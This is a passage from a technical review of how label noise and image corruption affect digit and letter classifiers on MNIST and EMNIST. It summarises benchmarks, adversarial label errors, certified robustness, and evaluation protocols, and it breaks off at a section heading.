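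More data of the same kind would not help, because the affected images have a relative signal strength of zero. If they make up 20% of the images in a ten-class problem, the bounds of Zhu and colleagues imply that 18 to 20 percentage points of error would remain however much data was added, which is close to the loss on MNIST.

The position of a cluster also matters. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) compared several patterns on artificial data consisting of points in a plane, in up to ten overlapping classes with 100 training points each. One pattern mostly mislabels points near the boundary between two classes. Another, called GapMax, mostly mislabels points far from any boundary, where the true class is much more likely than the next most likely class. GapMax clearly lowered a small network's accuracy even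 at noise rates of 10% and 20%.

Label errors near a class boundary can shift it, but the images there are ambiguous anyway, while errors deep inside a class can create a new boundary among typical images. People probably mislabel ambiguous images more often than typical ones, so GapMax is better treated as a worst case than as a model of ordinary annotation.

Oyen and colleagues used a milder pattern on CIFAR-10, in which an image's chance of a wrong label depended on its visual similarity to other classes. They ran no tests on MNIST. The table shows their results for Co-teaching, which trains two networks, each on the examples that have low loss under the other.

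| Noise rate | Wrong classes per true class | Errors depend on class only | Errors depend on image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 40% | 1 | 67.8% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 2 | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| 60% | 1 | 22.8% | 28.8% |

The order is reversed in the last row. When 60% of a class's images, chosen at random, have the same wrong label, that label outnumbers the correct one among every kind of image in the class. Image-dependent errors leave some kinds with mostly correct labels. Accuracy therefore tends to fall earlier but less abruptly as noise increases when the errors are clustered. There are exceptions. For example, at 40% noise with one wrong class, symmetric cross-entropy scored 57.4% under class-dependent errors and 74.7% under image-dependent ones.

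### Labels from damaged images

In June 2026, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, introduced a way to produce image-dependent errors with a known cause. Their framework, CILN (Corruption-Induced Label Noise), works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a type of damage and a severity of 1, 3 or 5.
2. An optional filter, called clean-start, keeps only the images that every classifier in a pool labels correctly before any damage.
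3. The program damages each remaining image.
4. Each classifier in the pool computes a probability for every class from the damaged image.
5. The program averages these probabilities and stores the result with the original image, the damaged image and the true label.

Many training methods need a single label per image, so the experimenter picks one classifier at random for each image and uses its prediction as the label.

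One MNIST example is a 4 under shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor. As the noise gets more severe, it thickens the strokes and fills the gap at the top until the 4 looks like a 9. If two of the four classifiers then predict 9, the image has a 50% chance of being labeled 9. Impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels, can similarly turn a 5 into an 8 by closing its open curves.

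The pool for MNIST consists of two convolutional networks (LeNet-5 and ResNet-20), a fully connected network and a small Transformer. Islam and colleagues took the types of damage from MNIST-C, an existing collection of corrupted digits:

| Kind of damage | Types | Candidate settings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shot, impulse, spatter | 9 |
| Blur | Glass, motion | 6 |
| Geometric | Rotation, shear, translation, scaling | 12 |
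| Weather and digital | Fog, brightness | 6 |
| Structural | Edge outlines, dotted line, stripe, zigzag | 4 |

The structural types have only one severity each. The team left out the candidates that caused almost no uncertainty and released 30 of the 37, each with 27,000 images. Their noise rates range from 5.9% to 71.5%.

The errors often favour one digit, which Islam and colleagues call an attractor class. Impulse noise and brightness changes shift labels towards 8, and rotation shifts them towards 2. To check that the errors also depend on the image, the team measured the mean squared distance between each image's averaged probabilities and the average for its class. This distance is zero if the noise depends only on the class. It was positive in every MNIST setting they evaluated and highest for geometric damage such as rotation and shear, whose effect depends on the shape of the digit.

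The clean-start filter separates errors due to the damage from errors that the classifiers would have made anyway. Islam and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 with light frost, the filter reduced the noise rate from 10.1% to 2.8%, so most of those errors probably came from images that were already difficult. With moderate Gaussian noise, the rate fell only from 49.2% to 44.7%. The filter also removes images, which can upset the balance between classes.

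CILN has no EMNIST version. The closest EMNIST experiment is still the one that takes its labels from a weak linear classifier.

### Where Co-teaching and DivideMix failed

Islam and colleagues tested training methods only on CIFAR-10. The methods included Co-teaching and DivideMix. DivideMix uses each example's loss to sort it as probably correct or probably mislabelled, then uses the second group as unlabelled images. For comparison, they used PL-IDN, an older benchmark whose labels come from imperfect classifiers run on undamaged images.

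The table gives accuracy on clean test images, averaged over three runs. The networks trained on undamaged images with the noisy labels. The number after each type of damage is its severity.

| Source of labels | Noise rate | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-IDN, medium | 19.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| CILN, snow (3) | 19.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% | 67.6% |
| PL-IDN, high | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
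| CILN, contrast (5) | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| CILN, Gaussian noise (3) | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| CILN, pixelation (5) | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| CILN, glass blur (3) | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% |

At 19.4% noise, the two benchmarks give similar results. Near 48%, Co-teaching loses more than 20 points when the labels come from CILN, while ordinary training loses at most about four. The pixelation and glass-blur settings are less informative because they contain more noise than PL-IDN.

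Attractor classes explain more of Co-teaching's poor results with Gaussian noise than image damage does. The noise raised the share of images labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24.1% of the images with that label showed frogs. In the high-noise version of PL-IDN, the largest such increase was eight points. Islam and colleagues argue that a wrong label can fit the damaged image, so it no longer produces a high loss. That cannot be the whole reason, because Co-teaching did about as badly when it trained on undamaged images (44.9%) as on damaged ones (44.7%).

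If the ten classes started equal in size, about 48% of the images of other animals and objects kept their correct label, and about 27% had the label "frog". The correct label was still more common than "frog" on average, which may be why ordinary training coped. However, Co-teaching keeps only about half of the examples at this noise rate. A network that learns early to predict "frog" for many images will give "frog" labels on those images a low loss, and these examples could then make up most of the ones kept. Co-teaching also failed with the clean-start filter, scoring 46.4% under Gaussian noise, compared with 58.7% for ordinary training.

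The evidence on DivideMix is weaker, because in Islam and colleagues' tests it trailed ordinary training by about ten points or more even at low noise. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results on CIFAR-10, where DivideMix's best accuracy at 20% image-dependent noise was 92.0%, compared with 85.4% for ordinary training. Islam and colleagues may have used a set-up that did not suit DivideMix, with too little data or training time, for example.

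### Errors chosen to mislead

Zhang and colleagues also tested these methods on MNIST with symmetric noise, image-dependent noise and BadLabel, a type of label error they designed. To create BadLabel, they trained a network on the correct labels (for 20 epochs on MNIST) and kept a running score of how well each possible label fit each image. They then picked the images with the lowest scores and gave each one its lowest-scoring label. The errors tend to form clusters far from the class boundaries, much like those of GapMax.

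The table shows MNIST accuracy at the end of training.

| Method | Errors | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Symmetric | 94.3% | 80.3% | 51.8% | 22.3% |
| Ordinary training | Image-dependent | 87.7% | 70.9% | 47.7% | 23.6% |
| Ordinary training | BadLabel | 82.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 15.9% |
| Co-teaching | Symmetric | 97.3% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 70.1% |
| Co-teaching | Image-dependent | 91.9% | 74.4% | 57.7% | 28.1% |
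| Co-teaching | BadLabel | 87.4% | 60.0% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| DivideMix | Symmetric | 98.8% | 96.2% | 91.9% | 61.8% |
| DivideMix | Image-dependent | 88.9% | 68.2% | 43.7% | 21.2% |
| DivideMix | BadLabel | 83.3% | 62.0% | 42.4% | 19.7% |

Under BadLabel, ordinary training ends with accuracy near 1 − η, as expected if wrong labels dominate whole regions of the input space. Co-teaching and DivideMix lose most of their advantage over ordinary training even under the milder image-dependent noise. At a noise rate of 40%, Co-teaching beats ordinary training by about 15 points with symmetric errors but by less than four with image-dependent errors, and DivideMix does worse than ordinary training with image-dependent errors.

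Early stopping also helps less against BadLabel. With 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training reached 97.5% accuracy in its best epoch, 17 points above its final accuracy. Under BadLabel, the best epoch reached only 74.4%. Both figures are optimistic because Zhang and colleagues chose the best epoch by its test accuracy. Early stopping relies on networks learning correct labels first, but on CIFAR-10 the team observed that networks fitted BadLabel's wrong labels before the correct ones.

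BadLabel is not the worst case for every method. ProMix, another method that selects examples, scored 99.6% on MNIST at 20% BadLabel noise, but only 66.3% at 40%. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, Robust DivideMix, first changes the labels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which makes the wrong ones easier to distinguish again. At 40% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, its best accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 58.4% for DivideMix. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of the label change to the noise rate, which a user would not normally know, and they list no MNIST results for Robust DivideMix.

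### Guarantees against flipped labels

A measured curve covers only the error patterns someone has tried, and a more carefully chosen pattern might do more damage. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that gives, for each test image, a number r and a proof that changing any r training labels would leave the prediction the same.

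The idea is to add noise on purpose. Imagine flipping each training label with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this for every possible set of flips. The final prediction is the majority vote, weighted by how likely each set is. A few changed labels have little effect on such a vote if the majority is large. With two classes and a majority share p, the prediction is safe against r changes as long as

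r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

At q = 0.4, a 99% majority guarantees that changing up to 19 training labels won't change the prediction. To guarantee this for 1,000 labels, the minority's share must be below about 10⁻⁷¹, which is far too small to estimate by training a sample of classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound p with a formula. A higher q makes the vote less sensitive to changed labels but also shrinks the majority.

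They tested the method on telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, with 13,007 training images. A network trained on the other eight digits supplied the image features, so an attacker could not corrupt the features by flipping the labels of the 1s and 7s. For each number of flipped labels, the table shows the share of test images that the classifier is guaranteed to classify correctly when up to that many labels are flipped. For comparison, it includes results for an ordinary network under the best attacks they found.

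| Flipped labels | Share of training set | Ordinary network under attack | Guaranteed, q = 0.3 | Guaranteed, q = 0.4 | Guaranteed, q = 0.475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 72.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 91.6% | 89.2% | 82.5% | 71.2% |
| 500 | 3.8% | 46.7% | 74.7% | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 15.0% | 57.3% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
| 2,000 | 15.4% | 0.7% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 63.8% |

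The attacker may choose a different set of flips for each test image, so these figures do not describe a single corrupted training set. The ordinary network's figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them, while the guaranteed figures are lower limits that hold against any attack on the labels. At 500 flips, the guaranteed figure is 28 points above the ordinary network's upper limit.

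The guarantee comes with lower accuracy when few labels are wrong, and it weakens quickly on harder tasks. With all ten digits and simpler features, the best guaranteed accuracy was 57.1% for one flipped label and 20.1% for 500 (0.8% of the training set). Ordinary networks are far more accurate under random errors, but they have no guarantee for other error patterns.

### How much a noise rate can predict

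A learner that follows the most common label in a group of similar images will misclassify the group if just over half of its images share the same wrong label. Errors at rate η can therefore make it misclassify up to about 2η of all images. The digit flips come close to this limit at noise rates just above 25%.

For such a learner, accuracy on MNIST stays between roughly 90% and 99% at a noise rate of 5%, but can fall anywhere from about 20% to 98% at a rate of 40%. A low noise rate is therefore enough to estimate accuracy, but a high one is little help unless the pattern of errors is known. Even the lower limits don't hold if an attacker can choose new errors for every test image, or if the network memorizes individual labels.

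The share of images whose most likely recorded label is wrong would be a better predictor. The theory in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) sets a similar condition for two classes, requiring their error probabilities to add up to less than 1 for every image, not just on average.

This share is hard to measure in ordinary datasets, which have one label per image. CILN stores the averaged probabilities for every image, so an experimenter could calculate the share for each of the 30 MNIST settings and test whether it predicts accuracy better than the noise rate does.

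## Corrupted images in training and in testing

Sample corruption damages the images but leaves their labels correct. In one type of experiment, researchers train a network on damaged images and test it on clean ones to find out how much it can learn from poor data. In another, they train it on clean images and test it on damaged ones to find out how it handles input unlike its training set.

Papers describe both training on corrupted images and testing on them as tests of robustness to noise, but success in one doesn't imply success in the other. Small networks have learned to read digits from training images in which three quarters of the pixels were random. Some networks trained on clean digits fail when tested under noise that leaves a digit easy for a person to read.

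### Training on damaged images

Tahmassebpur and colleagues ran a detailed sweep of the first kind. Their replacement noise swaps a pixel for a random grey value between 0 (black) and 1 (white) with probability p, and their additive noise mixes random noise into every pixel with weight p. At p = 0.75, replacement noise leaves about 196 of an image's 784 pixels unchanged and erases the rest, while additive noise reduces every pixel to a quarter of its original strength and adds noise with weight 0.75.

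The main sweep covered 21 levels of replacement noise, with 100 small networks at each level. The team trimmed MNIST to 5,421 training images per digit, and each image kept the same noise through all 20 epochs.

When three quarters of the pixels in the training images were replaced, the networks still classified 80–90% of clean MNIST test images correctly, although a person can hardly make out the training digits. Accuracy was 70–80% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). At p = 0.8, accuracy was still around 70% or higher on all three datasets.

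### Why heavy noise leads to averaging

The information survives because the noise differs from image to image while the digit's shape recurs. At p = 0.75, a white pixel has an average value of 0.625 after the noise and a black one 0.375, each with a standard deviation of about 0.33. This variation obscures the 0.25 difference in a single image, but averaging 5,421 images reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0045, and the shape becomes clearly visible.

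Nobody tells the network to average its training images, so Tahmassebpur and colleagues worked out why it would. They studied an extremely wide network trained with squared error. Earlier theory had shown that such a network classifies a test image by measuring its similarity to every training image and combining their labels. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The similarity depends on the images only through their overlap, which is the product of their pixel values averaged over all pixels. For simplicity, the theory first shifts and scales each clean image so that its pixels have mean 0 and mean square 1.
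2. At p = 1, the training images are pure noise. All of them have the same expected overlap with the test image, and all pairs have the same expected overlap with each other, so nothing favours any class.
3. Just below p = 1, the expected overlap between the clean test image and a noisy training image changes by 1 − p times the overlap of their clean versions. The overlap between two noisy training images changes only by a multiple of (1 − p)². At p = 0.95, these factors are 0.05 and 0.0025, so the second change hardly matters.
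4. The training images therefore still count equally, and each one raises its class's score in proportion to how much its clean version resembles the test image.
5. Adding up these contributions within a class gives the overlap between the test image and the class's average image.

The network picks the class i with the highest value of

(1/d) Σ x(k) (m(i, k) − m(k)),

where d is the number of pixels, x(k) is pixel k of the test image, m(i, k) is that pixel's average over the clean images of class i, and m(k) is its average over all classes. The number of layers, the activation function and the type of noise affect only the constants that multiply this score and the random variation around it. Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this a nearest-class-mean rule. Strictly, the highest score is certain to identify the nearest average only if the squared pixel values of each class average add up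 to the same total.

A toy example with two-by-two images illustrates the rule. Ink pixels have the value 1 and background pixels −1. One class is vertical strokes down the left side, and the other is horizontal strokes along the top.

| Pixel | Vertical average | Horizontal average | Overall average | Vertical minus overall | Horizontal minus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
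| Top right | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom right | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A clean vertical stroke has the pixel values 1, −1, 1 and −1. Its score is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 for the vertical class and −0.5 for the horizontal one. The top-left and bottom-right pixels contribute 0 because their values are the same in both classes.

Suppose the training images have noise at p = 0.9. Only a tenth of the signal remains, so the scores shrink to 0.05 and −0.05, a gap of 0.1. The noise typically changes this gap by about 0.71/√n, where n is the number of training images per class. With four images per class, the change is 0.35, and the accuracy is close to chance. With 5,000, it is 0.01, and the right class scores higher almost every time. Real MNIST images have 196 times as many pixels, which reduces the noise in the overlap by another factor of 14.

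In general, the theory predicts that the signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to

(1 − p)² d N/C,

where N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. Halving the surviving signal therefore quadruples the number of images needed, the same square law as for label noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the effect of N and d at p = 0.97, with 1,000 to 4,000 training images and digits enlarged to as much as 64 by 64 pixels. On a logarithmic plot the ratio rose with a slope of 1.03, compared with a predicted slope of 1. Enlarging a digit adds no new detail, but every extra pixel receives its own noise, so there is more to average.

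### How far the theory reaches

Near p = 0.9 in the main sweep, the networks were about as accurate as a classifier that uses clean class averages. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the class-average classifier's accuracy does not change with p, while the networks' accuracy starts above it and falls to 10%, so the two must be equal at some value of p.

A second experiment provides much better evidence. The team trained networks with 2,048 units per layer on 4,000 images, using squared error, as the theory assumes. They fitted three constants in the formula at p = 0.97, and the formula then reproduced the networks' decline in accuracy from p = 0.9 to p = 1. At p = 0.97, it also matched the networks' average outputs for individual test images almost exactly.

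The networks began to depart from the formula when p fell below about 0.9. The theory therefore does not apply to the 80–90% accuracy at p = 0.75, where the networks probably use finer detail than class averages.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues did not use EMNIST, and there appears to be no published sweep of this kind on it. Their formula suggests that EMNIST Balanced would be harder, because it has only 2,400 training images per class. It should have the same signal-to-noise ratio at about p = 0.85 as the trimmed MNIST has at p = 0.9. EMNIST Letters has 4,800 images per class but puts the capital and small forms of each letter in one class. The average of A and a resembles neither, so a network that can rely only on class averages should do badly on such letters even with plenty of data.

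### Matching the training noise to the test noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the noise in the training and test images independently, with 20 training runs at each training noise level. The best training noise level was about equal to the test level, and clean training images were best only for clean tests. Matching the levels means the network is tested on the same kind of image it was trained on, while noisy test images are new to a network trained on clean digits.

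Accuracy was highest on clean test images regardless of the noise used in training, so adding noise to a clean image to make it resemble the training set would not help.

In their experiments, training at about p = 0.65 gave the highest accuracy averaged over all test levels from 0 to 1, which supports using that level when the test noise is unknown. The average counts nearly unreadable images as much as clean ones, so a lower level would suit an application in which most images are only slightly noisy.

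In the main sweep, each training image kept the same noise throughout, but in this sweep the program drew new noise each time the network saw an image. At p = 0.75, the chance that fresh noise hides a given pixel in all 20 epochs is only 0.3%, so the network gets far more information about each digit. The paper describes the clean-test curve as the same in both sweeps, but the details in its appendix make them different experiments.

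Full matching may not be necessary to get much of the benefit. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied the share of noisy images in the CIFAR-10 training set. Making as little as 5% of the training images noisy substantially improved accuracy on noisy test images. As the share of noisy images grew, accuracy on clean test images stayed fairly stable when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but fell when it was 0.3 or 0.5.

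### MNIST-C

The standard benchmark for the opposite experiment, in which only the test images are damaged, is *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019). It applies 15 kinds of damage to the MNIST test set, including sensor noise, blur, shifted digits and superimposed zigzags. The CILN framework later used the same kinds of damage to generate wrong labels.

Mu and Gilmer started with 31 corruptions from earlier work and selected 15. Each had to lower the accuracy of modern networks, leave the digit recognizable, plausibly occur in real images, and add variety. To judge variety, they trained networks on many combinations of the 31 and dropped corruptions that affected accuracy in much the same way as others.

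They tuned the severity of each corruption so that it caused errors but kept the digits readable. If the damage turned a 4 into a 9, or into a smudge, the original label would no longer be a fair standard. They checked readability by looking through the images themselves and report no measured human accuracy. Most of their ordinary network's mistakes were on digits that a person can read easily.

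That network, a small convolutional one trained on clean MNIST, scored 99.2% on clean test images. Its accuracy averaged 90.7% over the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C, with about 12 times as many errors. The paper reports a higher average, 91.2%, because it includes the clean test set as a sixteenth entry.

The table shows some of the results. The second and third columns of figures are for the same network after further training on damaged images. The last column is for a different network that had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to cause errors.

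| Damage to test images | Trained on clean images | Further training on the 30 other corruptions | Further training on this corruption | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 98.3% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 57.5% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 99.3% | 44.6% |
| Rotation | 93.7% | 94.3% | 99.1% | 91.5% |
| Scaling | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
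| Stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% | 62.5% |
| Edge outlines | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% | 79.8% |
| Translation | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% | 53.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 90.7% | 92.2% | 99.1% | 78.8% |

Translation and edge outlines cause more than half of the ordinary network's errors. MNIST digits are all centred, so the network was never trained on one near the edge of the frame. On the other 13 corruptions, its error rate is about six times the clean rate. The MNIST-C average therefore depends heavily on a network's performance on these two unusual corruptions.

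Training on a corruption nearly eliminates the errors it causes, as the results on matched noise suggest. Training on the 30 other corruptions helps little on average, because losses on scaling and stripes offset large gains on translation. Mu and Gilmer concluded that training on the benchmark's own corruptions defeats its purpose, since the score no longer measures how a network handles unfamiliar corruptions.

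### Random noise and chosen changes

The poor results of adversarial training seem to conflict with an argument by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For a linear classifier, they note an exact relation between errors under random noise and the smallest change that causes an error. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors with probability μ on a given image, the nearest misclassified image is at a distance of

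−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. Random noise of that strength typically moves a 784-pixel image by 2.8, or 12 times as far, because nearly all of its movement is in harmless directions.

Ford and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, roughly follow the same relation. This suggests that defences against deliberately chosen changes should also help against random noise, as they did on CIFAR-10.

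Unlike pixels in photographs, nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network can resist small changes by treating everything above about 0.5 as white and everything below it as black. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work showing that adversarial training on MNIST produced networks that do this. Thresholding removes small changes to each pixel but doesn't help when fog or extra brightness pushes the whole background past the cut-off. A defence that succeeds on MNIST may therefore rely on a peculiarity of the dataset.

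### Learning rules other than backpropagation

The networks so far all learned by backpropagation, which sends the output error backwards through the network's own connections to work out how each parameter should change. Researchers have also tested other learning rules on noisy digits, often because those rules are closer to biology or suit low-power hardware. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (Liu and Chen, 2025) reports resilience to noise in a network's weights and internal states, but this differs from resilience to corrupted images.

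**Direct feedback alignment** sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through fixed random connections. In *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry*, Safaai, Reddy and Sabatini (2026) studied a version that rescales each update so that the directions in which a layer's input varies most do not dominate it. Rescaling should help the network learn the digit if those directions mostly reflect irrelevant background. They therefore predicted that it would help on digits with photographs behind them, and fixed this prediction and the statistical tests before looking at the final test results.

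In one dataset, the training and test images were blends of 35% digit and 65% greyscale CIFAR-10 photograph. The other was an older set of MNIST digits with photographic backgrounds. Each network had 10,000 training images and 60 seconds of learning time. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Data | Backpropagation | Direct feedback alignment | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean MNIST | 95.8% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
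| 20% wrong training labels | 90.0% | 90.5% | 89.4% |
| Digits mixed with photographs | 79.2% | 79.1% | 78.3% |
| Older background set | 73.0% | 73.9% | 74.0% |

The prediction failed. Rescaling lowered accuracy on the mixed digits by about 0.8 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests, and significantly worsened cross-entropy. It made no clear difference on the older set. The same method had raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 by 2.3 points, so a paper without predictions fixed in advance could easily have reported only that gain.

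The table also suggests that random feedback handles cluttered images about as well as backpropagation does. This comparison was not one of the planned tests, and the short training time may hide differences.

**Hebbian learning** strengthens links between units that are active together. *RECAP* (Zhang, 2026) combines it with a random recurrent network of 1,024 units that is never trained. The network receives each image for 60 steps, and the program sorts each unit's average activity into one of eight levels. For every digit, a table holds an entry for each pair of units. When a training image of that digit puts both units in the same level, their entry rises by 0.6, up to a maximum of 1; otherwise it shrinks by 4%. The 30% of pairs with the highest entries form the digit's prototype, and the program assigns a new image to the digit whose prototype shares the most pairs with it.

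After training on clean images only, RECAP had a relative corruption error of 34.1%, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary network with one hidden layer. A standard linear output layer on the same random network had an error of 55.0%, so the gain comes from the prototypes. Zhang's test set applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark for photographs, to MNIST at five severities. Zhang calls it MNIST-C, but it is different from Mu and Gilmer's test set of that name, so the results are not comparable with the table above.

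The relative score also makes RECAP look better than it is. The score is the increase in a classifier's error when images are damaged, divided by the same increase for a reference network, AlexNet. A classifier that ignored the image and guessed would score 0%, better than RECAP, because its error never rises. RECAP gets 11.7% of clean digits wrong, and the ordinary network gets 1.9% wrong. If damage adds D percentage points to AlexNet's error, it adds roughly 0.34D to RECAP's and 0.52D to the ordinary network's. RECAP would then make fewer errors overall than the ordinary network only when D is above about 54 points, which requires very severe damage.

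**Hyperdimensional computing** represents each image as a very long vector, adds up the vectors of each class's training images to form a prototype, and assigns a new image to the class with the most similar prototype. This is class averaging again, applied to a different description of the image. *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kusari, 2026) used 10,000-entry vectors that encode edge directions, the overall shape and any holes in the character. The number of holes, such as two in an 8 and one in a 6, stays the same when the character is rotated or resized.

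Kusari tested this method on MNIST and EMNIST Letters, in one of the few studies to run noise tests on EMNIST. The study compared the method with a network with five convolutional layers and trained both on clean images.

| Test images | MNIST, network | MNIST, hyperdimensional | Letters, network | Letters, hyperdimensional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 97.68% | 93.21% | 89.37% |
| Rotation (20°) | 99.16% | 97.61% | 93.21% | 89.25% |
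| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 11.35% | 88.79% | 3.84% | 50.80% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 10% of pixels | 40.1% | 77.29% | 31.51% | 40.06% |
| 8-by-8 square removed | 92.2% | 93.34% | 82.34% | 82.11% |
| Shrunk to 75% | 94.36% | 92.29% | 3.85% | 5.12% |

Kusari concludes that the hyperdimensional method is much more robust to pixel noise. That conclusion depends on whether the network's results are right.

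### Is the EMNIST baseline sound?

Under mild Gaussian noise, the network's accuracy on Letters falls from 93.21% to 3.84%. The test set has 800 images of each of the 26 letters, so a classifier that always chose the same letter would score 3.85%. On MNIST, the network's accuracy of 11.35% equals the share of 1s in the test set. In both cases, the network almost certainly gave the same answer for every image.

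One of the adversarially trained networks in Mu and Gilmer's tests collapsed like this, scoring 10.4% on brightened digits. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) reports that an MNIST model's accuracy fell to about 18% under Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.05 (a standard deviation of about 0.22). It attributes the drop to changes in the background pixels, which are uniformly black in clean MNIST images.

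Kusari's network may be especially sensitive to such changes because it uses batch normalization, which typically rescales each layer's activity using averages stored during training. Noise across a black background could shift the activity far from those averages.

But noise of 0.1 is very weak for MNIST. Rounding every pixel to black or white would remove nearly all of it, since a change from 0 to above 0.5 would be five standard deviations. Other networks handle much more:

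- Ford and colleagues list 96.9% for an ordinarily trained MNIST network at a noise level of 0.3, compared with 99.2% on clean images.
- A residual network in *Robust learning with implicit residual networks* (2019) scored 98.2% at 0.1 and 89.2% at 0.2, although apparently on noisy copies of the 1,000 digits it had trained on.
- *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) reports more than 95% at both 0.1 and 0.5 on black-and-white MNIST digits, but the network may have met the noise in training too.

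The rotation results are harder to explain as a property of the network. On Letters, it scored 93.21% on both clean and rotated images. With 20,800 test images, the two totals can differ by at most one correct answer, although rotation should change the predictions for many letters. On MNIST, the network did slightly better on rotated digits, whereas Mu and Gilmer's network lost more than five points under their rotation. Kusari's simpler hyperdimensional method, which encodes raw pixels, fell from 95.5% to 18.3% on rotated MNIST digits, so the rotation did alter the images in that test. Perhaps the network was tested on unrotated images by mistake. Training on rotated images could also make it robust, but an identical score would still be unlikely.

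The results on shrunken letters suggest a fault in the data. Kusari proves that the shape and hole descriptors do not change with size, and the hyperdimensional method scored 92.29% on shrunken MNIST digits. On shrunken letters it scored only 5.12%, and the network scored 3.85%. Two different methods that both succeed on digits are unlikely to fail completely on the same letters if those letters are readable. The program that shrank the letters may have produced blank or badly distorted images.

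The comparison is therefore probably flawed, at least for rotation and shrinking. The Gaussian result is less certain. Networks sometimes really collapse under noise, but a mismatch in pixel scaling between the training and noisy images would also make a network give the same answer for every image. Until someone repeats the test, 3.84% is not good evidence that convolutional networks fail on slightly noisy letters, or that hyperdimensional computing has a large advantage. The results with part of the image removed look normal, and in those the two methods perform almost equally on Letters.

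Kusari has released the code, so the checks are simple. One could look at a few of the altered images, compare their range of pixel values with the training set's, and count how often the network predicts each letter. Raising the noise from 0 in steps of 0.01 would also show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops as soon as the noise code runs.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) introduced EMNIST-DA, a test set of altered versions of the 47-class EMNIST data. It is the closest EMNIST counterpart to MNIST-C, and was designed to study changes in the measuring equipment, such as a different camera or scanner. The paper's method stores a summary of how each internal feature of the network is distributed on clean data. When the images change, it adjusts the network, starting with the early layers, to restore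 those distributions. This requires neither new labels nor the original training images, so it could also help when the noise is unknown until the network is in use.

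## How the choice of protocol changes the result

A noise curve depends on both the algorithm and the protocol, meaning the rules for stopping training, choosing settings and scoring the result. In one MNIST test with 72% wrong labels, where the only change was the stopping rule, a network trained with cross-entropy scored 34% when training ran to the last epoch and 88% when a simple rule stopped it earlier.

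### Which epoch counts

When labels are noisy, accuracy on clean test images often rises for a few epochs and then falls as the network memorizes errors. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three different scores for each training run:

- **Best-epoch accuracy** is the highest test accuracy at any point in training.
- **Last-epochs accuracy** is the average test accuracy over the final few epochs.
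- **Validation-selected accuracy** is the test accuracy at the epoch that did best on a validation set with noisy labels.

Finding the best epoch requires clean test labels, which a user with noisy data does not have. The best epoch can also be much better than the last. The gap was 17 points in the BadLabel experiments with 40% symmetric noise on MNIST.

Last-epochs accuracy doesn't require clean labels for choosing an epoch, but it depends on how long the experimenter trains the model. Differences in training length probably explain much of the gap between 98% and 74% in the two cross-entropy sweeps at the same noise rate. Validation-selected accuracy comes closest to what a user could achieve, if noisy labels are good enough for picking the epoch.

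### Stopping by accuracy on noisy labels

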